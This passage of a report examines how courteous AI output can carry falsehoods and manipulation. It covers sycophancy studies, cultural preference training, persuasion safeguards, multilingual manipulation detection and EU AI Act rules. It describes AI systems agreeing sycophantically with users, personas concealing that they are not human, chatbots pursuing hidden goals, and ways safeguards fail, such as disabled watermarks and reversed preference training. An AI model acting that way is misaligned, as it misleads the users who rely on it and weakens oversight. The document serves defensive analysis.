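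Other researchers have changed models' internal workings. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) through which a user's opinion biases the answer. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. A different set of heads was responsible when the user only asked "Are you sure?", so a single fix may not work against both kinds of pressure.

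*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering, a related method that shifts a model's internal activity away from agreement, also made the model agree less with correct statements. This side effect was larger where there was less sycophancy to correct. Agreement with correct statements fell by 30% with a neutral prompt, where the model was sycophantic in 5% of cases, but by only 3% with a casual prompt, where it was sycophantic in 93%.

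These methods are all meant to stop assistants from giving in to a user's mistake. They would do little about an operator who instructs a model to tell customers something false in a respectful tone.

### Training models not to offend

Other training aims to make models respect different cultures. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) wrote offensive questions about 11 cultures, such as one asking how immigrants devalue Arab labour markets. They trained three small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used either direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from the taarof study, or ORPO, which adds a penalty to push the model away from the rejected answer.

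The paper reports that harmful replies from one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 71.96% to 3.07%, but these figures come from different tests. The first comes from questions written about a particular culture, and the second from general questions that the researchers applied to every culture. The table compares figures from the same test.

| Test of Mistral 7B | Harmful replies before training | After DPO | After ORPO |
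|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific, single question | 71.96% | 38.67% | 2.35% |
| General, single question | 17.69% | 14.74% | 3.07% |
| Culture-specific, conversation | 19.65% | 1.60% | 0.83% |
| General, conversation | 31.70% | 0.36% | 0.12% |

ORPO worked well on every test, but DPO was less reliable. On single questions, DPO raised the share of harmful replies from another small model, Phi, from 9% to 33% on the general test and from 36% to 56% on the culture-specific one.

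This training would not stop a model from politely stating falsehoods. GPT-4 and a safety classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, not whether it was false, and human experts settled disagreements. The researchers also kept only questions that a program rated as toxic, so the models practised on insulting questions rather than polite requests for a lie. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA fell by less than 1 point, so the training seems to have made little difference to accuracy.

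Training a model to be culturally polite might help a manipulator. To avoid offending people, a model has to learn what they find disrespectful, and that knowledge is also useful to someone who wants to win their trust. GPT-4 rated the trained models between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for empathy, but without ratings for the untrained models, it is unclear how much of this came from the training. The risk is probably greater when developers teach a model what to do, as in the taarof training, than when they teach it what to avoid, because a model that only avoids insulting Bengalis, for example, is of little use to a fraudster.

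Preference training can also pass on habits that nobody intended to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used one model to write the preferred answers and another to write the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the data were neutral. The same thing happened with DPO and six similar methods.

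Banerjee and colleagues' data have a similar structure. For many of the offensive questions, the preferred answer came from a Llama model and the rejected one from Mistral. If the Llama models agreed with users more often than Mistral did, training could have passed on that habit along with cultural sensitivity. Banerjee and colleagues did not include a sycophancy benchmark when they checked for side effects.

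### Mitigations for persuasive models

El-Sayed and colleagues propose that developers start with the persuasion mechanisms most likely to weaken people's judgement. They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the highest risk, followed by a middle group of trust and rapport (which includes politeness), anthropomorphism, and changes to how choices are presented. Personalisation ranks lowest. They describe six safeguards that developers could apply to several of these mechanisms, but do not assign a particular safeguard to each one. The last column of the table applies their analysis to courteous falsehoods.

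| Safeguard | A weakness that El-Sayed and colleagues note | Would it catch a courteous falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Test participants must not expect persuasion | Yes, if it measures false beliefs and not just manipulative wording |
| Instructing a model not to manipulate | Fragile and unpredictable | Only if the instruction also covers accuracy |
| Prompting a model to detect manipulation | Attackers can get round it | Only if the model can check the facts |
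| Training a specialised detector | Needs labelled examples | Probably not, if the examples are mostly threats and fearmongering |
| Training on human or AI feedback | Raters may not notice manipulation, or may like it | Only if raters check the facts |
| Inspecting a model's internal workings | Very difficult in large models | Possibly, if the model internally represents the claim as false |

Feedback training is the safeguard most likely to backfire. Raters may prefer a charming wrong answer to a blunt correct one, and the model then learns to write more like the charming one. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could criticise answers before people rate them. This would help with polite falsehoods only if charm affected the assistants' judgements less than the raters'.

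Specialised detectors are feasible. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google company, had built detectors for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, but mention none for politeness.

### Rules, monitoring and disclosure

Companies can forbid deception in their terms of use, look for customers who break the rules, and remove their accounts. Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the two companies catch some deceivers this way. Their main advantage is that they can see a customer's instructions to the model. For example, the company behind the dating-app personas had instructed Claude never to reveal that they weren't human, so Anthropic did not need to judge the personas' tone.

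Monitoring is less useful against someone who asks for a single letter. A request for a respectful message from a bank to an elderly customer looks the same whether it comes from the bank or from a fraudster. Removal can also come too late, since the dating company's personas had already talked to thousands of people. The law also limits how closely a company may monitor its customers. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, providers should take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse, but without general monitoring.

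Disclosure tells people that they are talking to a machine. In theory, this should make the machine's politeness less persuasive, since being polite takes a chatbot no effort. Disclosure would also have exposed the personas on the dating apps, whose appeal depended on users believing they were human.

However, people can know that they are talking to an AI and still be persuaded by it. Participants in the experiment with supposedly American and Chinese chatbots knew this and still moved towards the chatbot's position, although the size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison. A label also doesn't reveal what the operator wants, so someone who learns that the bank's assistant is a chatbot still doesn't know that it favours the most profitable fund. Making claims easy to check may help more, since people who ran a fact-check on the chatty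 health assistant found its false claims less credible.

### Detecting manipulation outside English

Automatic manipulation detectors would be most useful if they worked in every language in which a model can be polite. *CultureManip* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 film conversations in each of four languages. The model and two native speakers per language labelled each conversation as manipulative or not.

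| Language | Agreement between the two people | Reported agreement between the model and the people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 48% |
| Spanish | 76% | 41% |
| Chinese | 50% | 28% |
| Tagalog | 37% | 20% |

According to the paper, the last figure means that the model disagreed with people 80% of the time in Tagalog. That cannot be right if all three raters labelled the same conversations. Every label is either "yes" or "no", so at least two of the three raters must agree on each conversation, and the agreement rates for the three pairs must add up to at least 100%. In Tagalog they would add up to 37 + 20 + 20 = 77%.

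The reported figures make more sense as the share of conversations on which the model and both people agreed. If so, the model matched the two people in 48 of the 62 English conversations on which they agreed with each other, or 77%. It would have matched them in 54% of such conversations in Spanish, 56% in Chinese and 54% in Tagalog, which is close to guessing. The model would still be better in English, but no worse in Tagalog than in Spanish.

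The paper suggests that indirect, polite speech hides manipulation in the other three languages. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. One Spanish annotator identified manipulation from name-calling and belittlement, which are impolite, and a Tagalog annotator complained about poor translation. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors work now.

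Reliance on film dialogue is a common weakness in this research. According to *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025), the 4,000 conversations in MentalManip, a widely used English collection, come from film scripts. The paper's own collection, ReaMent, has 5,000 conversations from web videos, including interviews and group discussions. These should sound more natural, though people who know they are on camera may behave differently from a fraudster in a private chat. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) points out that manipulation depends on context, which makes it harder to detect than openly toxic language. For example, a compliment from a new acquaintance may be manipulative only because a request for money follows a month later.

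Fact-checking is less sensitive to language. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested whether six models could match claims to existing fact-checks in 20 languages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed matches and false alarms. Across four prompting methods, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 77 in English, 75 in Hindi, 73 in Korean, 62 in Polish and 58 in Burmese.

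These scores are not comparable with CultureManip's percentages because the tasks and measures differ. They do suggest that matching claims is feasible in many languages, though it works noticeably less well in Burmese. Politeness should matter less for this task, although a vague hint may contain no claim to match. The method's main limitation is that it only works for claims someone has already checked. It could catch a polite message that recommends ginger over chemotherapy, but probably not one that invents a delivery fee for a particular customer.

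### Articles 5 and 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation outright, while Article 50 requires disclosure. Both apply as of December 2026. Under Article 5(1)(a), four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
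3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The prohibition applies only if there is also a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, and it does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission's guidelines say that authorities should interpret it narrowly, partly because it carries the Act's highest fines, which can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

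These conditions are the same for rude and polite systems. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out scams, and such a chatbot could be affectionate throughout. The prohibition can apply even if the provider intends no deception, since a system may learn deceptive techniques by itself. But an assistant that occasionally invents facts may fall outside the prohibition, particularly if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

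The guidelines also leave some room for cultural differences. Authorities should normally consider a system's effect on an average member of the affected group. The guidelines borrow this idea from consumer law, which takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. An authority could therefore ask how a message in respectful Turkish would affect elderly Turkish speakers in Germany, rather than how a translation would affect the average German.

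Breaches of Article 50 carry lower fines, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but do not require proof of harm. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the article's main duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it.

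The table applies the two articles to cases like those in earlier sections, assuming the cases affect people in the EU. The answers are illustrative, since a court would need more facts.

| Case | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot politely steers customers towards its most profitable fund | May apply if it deceives them and serious losses are likely | The bank must disclose the AI, but not its goal |
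| A dating app's personas claim to be human | May apply if significant harm is likely | Requires disclosure |
| A fraudster sends a respectful letter that a model wrote | May apply if significant harm is likely | Requires a machine-readable mark, but no visible label |
| An assistant courteously gives the wrong tax deadline | Probably does not apply | Requires disclosure of the AI, but not accuracy |

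Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the recipient of the fraudster's letter that AI wrote it. The duty to disclose a chatbot covers only direct conversation, not text that a person sends, and the duty to disclose AI-generated text covers only publications on matters of public interest. The machine-readable mark remains, but the recipient won't see it. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that readers will not be able to distinguish Anthropic's watermarked text from other text, although the company plans to offer a detection tool. An email service could use such a tool to warn people about a message, but it would also flag letters from the many honest people who write with AI. Other laws already prohibit fraud, and the difficulty is usually finding the fraudster.

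It is too early to judge how well the rules work. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission gained its powers to investigate and enforce the rules on general-purpose models and prohibited practices only on 2 August 2026. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50. A visible label doesn't exempt a company from Article 5 if its chatbot still deceives people and the article's other conditions are met.

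California passed a narrower disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, in 2018. It banned using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Operators could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. Unlike Article 50, the law applied only when someone intended to mislead. It also covered only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, so it too left out a person who copies a model's letter and sends it.

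### The objection to filtering politeness

Politeness may help deceivers, but it is not a sign of bad intent. This is the main objection to filtering polite language or making models less polite. Doctors, teachers and honest banks need politeness too, so a filter for it would mostly block honest speech.

Even a detector aimed at manipulation would raise many false alarms, because manipulation is presumably rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are manipulative, and that a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of honest conversations. It would flag 4,995 honest conversations, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. If it misclassified indirect courtesy in Tagalog as manipulation and flagged 10% of honest Tagalog conversations, it would wrongly flag 9,990 of every 100,000 conversations in that language.

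Restricting politeness would also be unfair to people who don't use English. Models already tend to default to English manners, so English speakers would lose the least if developers stopped adapting models to other cultures. Assistants would seem ruder to speakers of Persian or Japanese, and a determined fraudster could still hire a native speaker.

A better approach is to target false claims, hidden goals and false identity, which are wrong in any tone:

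- **False claims:** Developers can train and test models for accuracy, and platforms can compare messages with existing fact-checks.
- **Hidden goals:** AI companies can look for them in operators' instructions, and lawmakers could require a bank's chatbot to disclose which products earn the bank the most.
- **False identity:** Disclosure rules cover chatbots that pretend to be human, and companies can ban customers who give them such instructions.

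This approach also covers the most suspect kinds of friendliness. A chatbot that says it has fallen in love with a user is making a false claim about itself, and a safeguard can treat it as one without penalising "please" or a respectful verb ending. Hints and selective facts are harder to deal with because each statement may be true. The European Commission's guidelines also draw on consumer law here. Under that law, accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. That principle could apply to a chatbot that praises a customer's prudence and mentions only the strengths of one fund.

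### Models that anyone can download

Many of these safeguards depend on a company controlling access to the model. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer then can't see users' instructions or cut off their access. Users can also disable a watermark that the software adds as it generates text.

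Safeguards added by training are harder to remove than a watermark, but not very hard. Shi and colleagues used a few thousand examples to noticeably change how honest small open models were under pressure, and the taarof training needed only a few hundred. Someone could take preference data like those of Banerjee and colleagues, swap the preferred and rejected answers, and train a model to give more offensive replies. The original data, which teach tact, would be more useful to a fraudster.

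Article 5 still applies to people who use open models, but an authority has to find them first. Safeguards at the receiving end are less affected, because an email service, a bank or a reader can check a claim without knowing which model wrote it. A news organisation could also use an open model to run its own checks without depending on an AI company. Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the fact-checking scores above, has public weights and scored 75 on average across the 20 languages with the best of the four ways of prompting.
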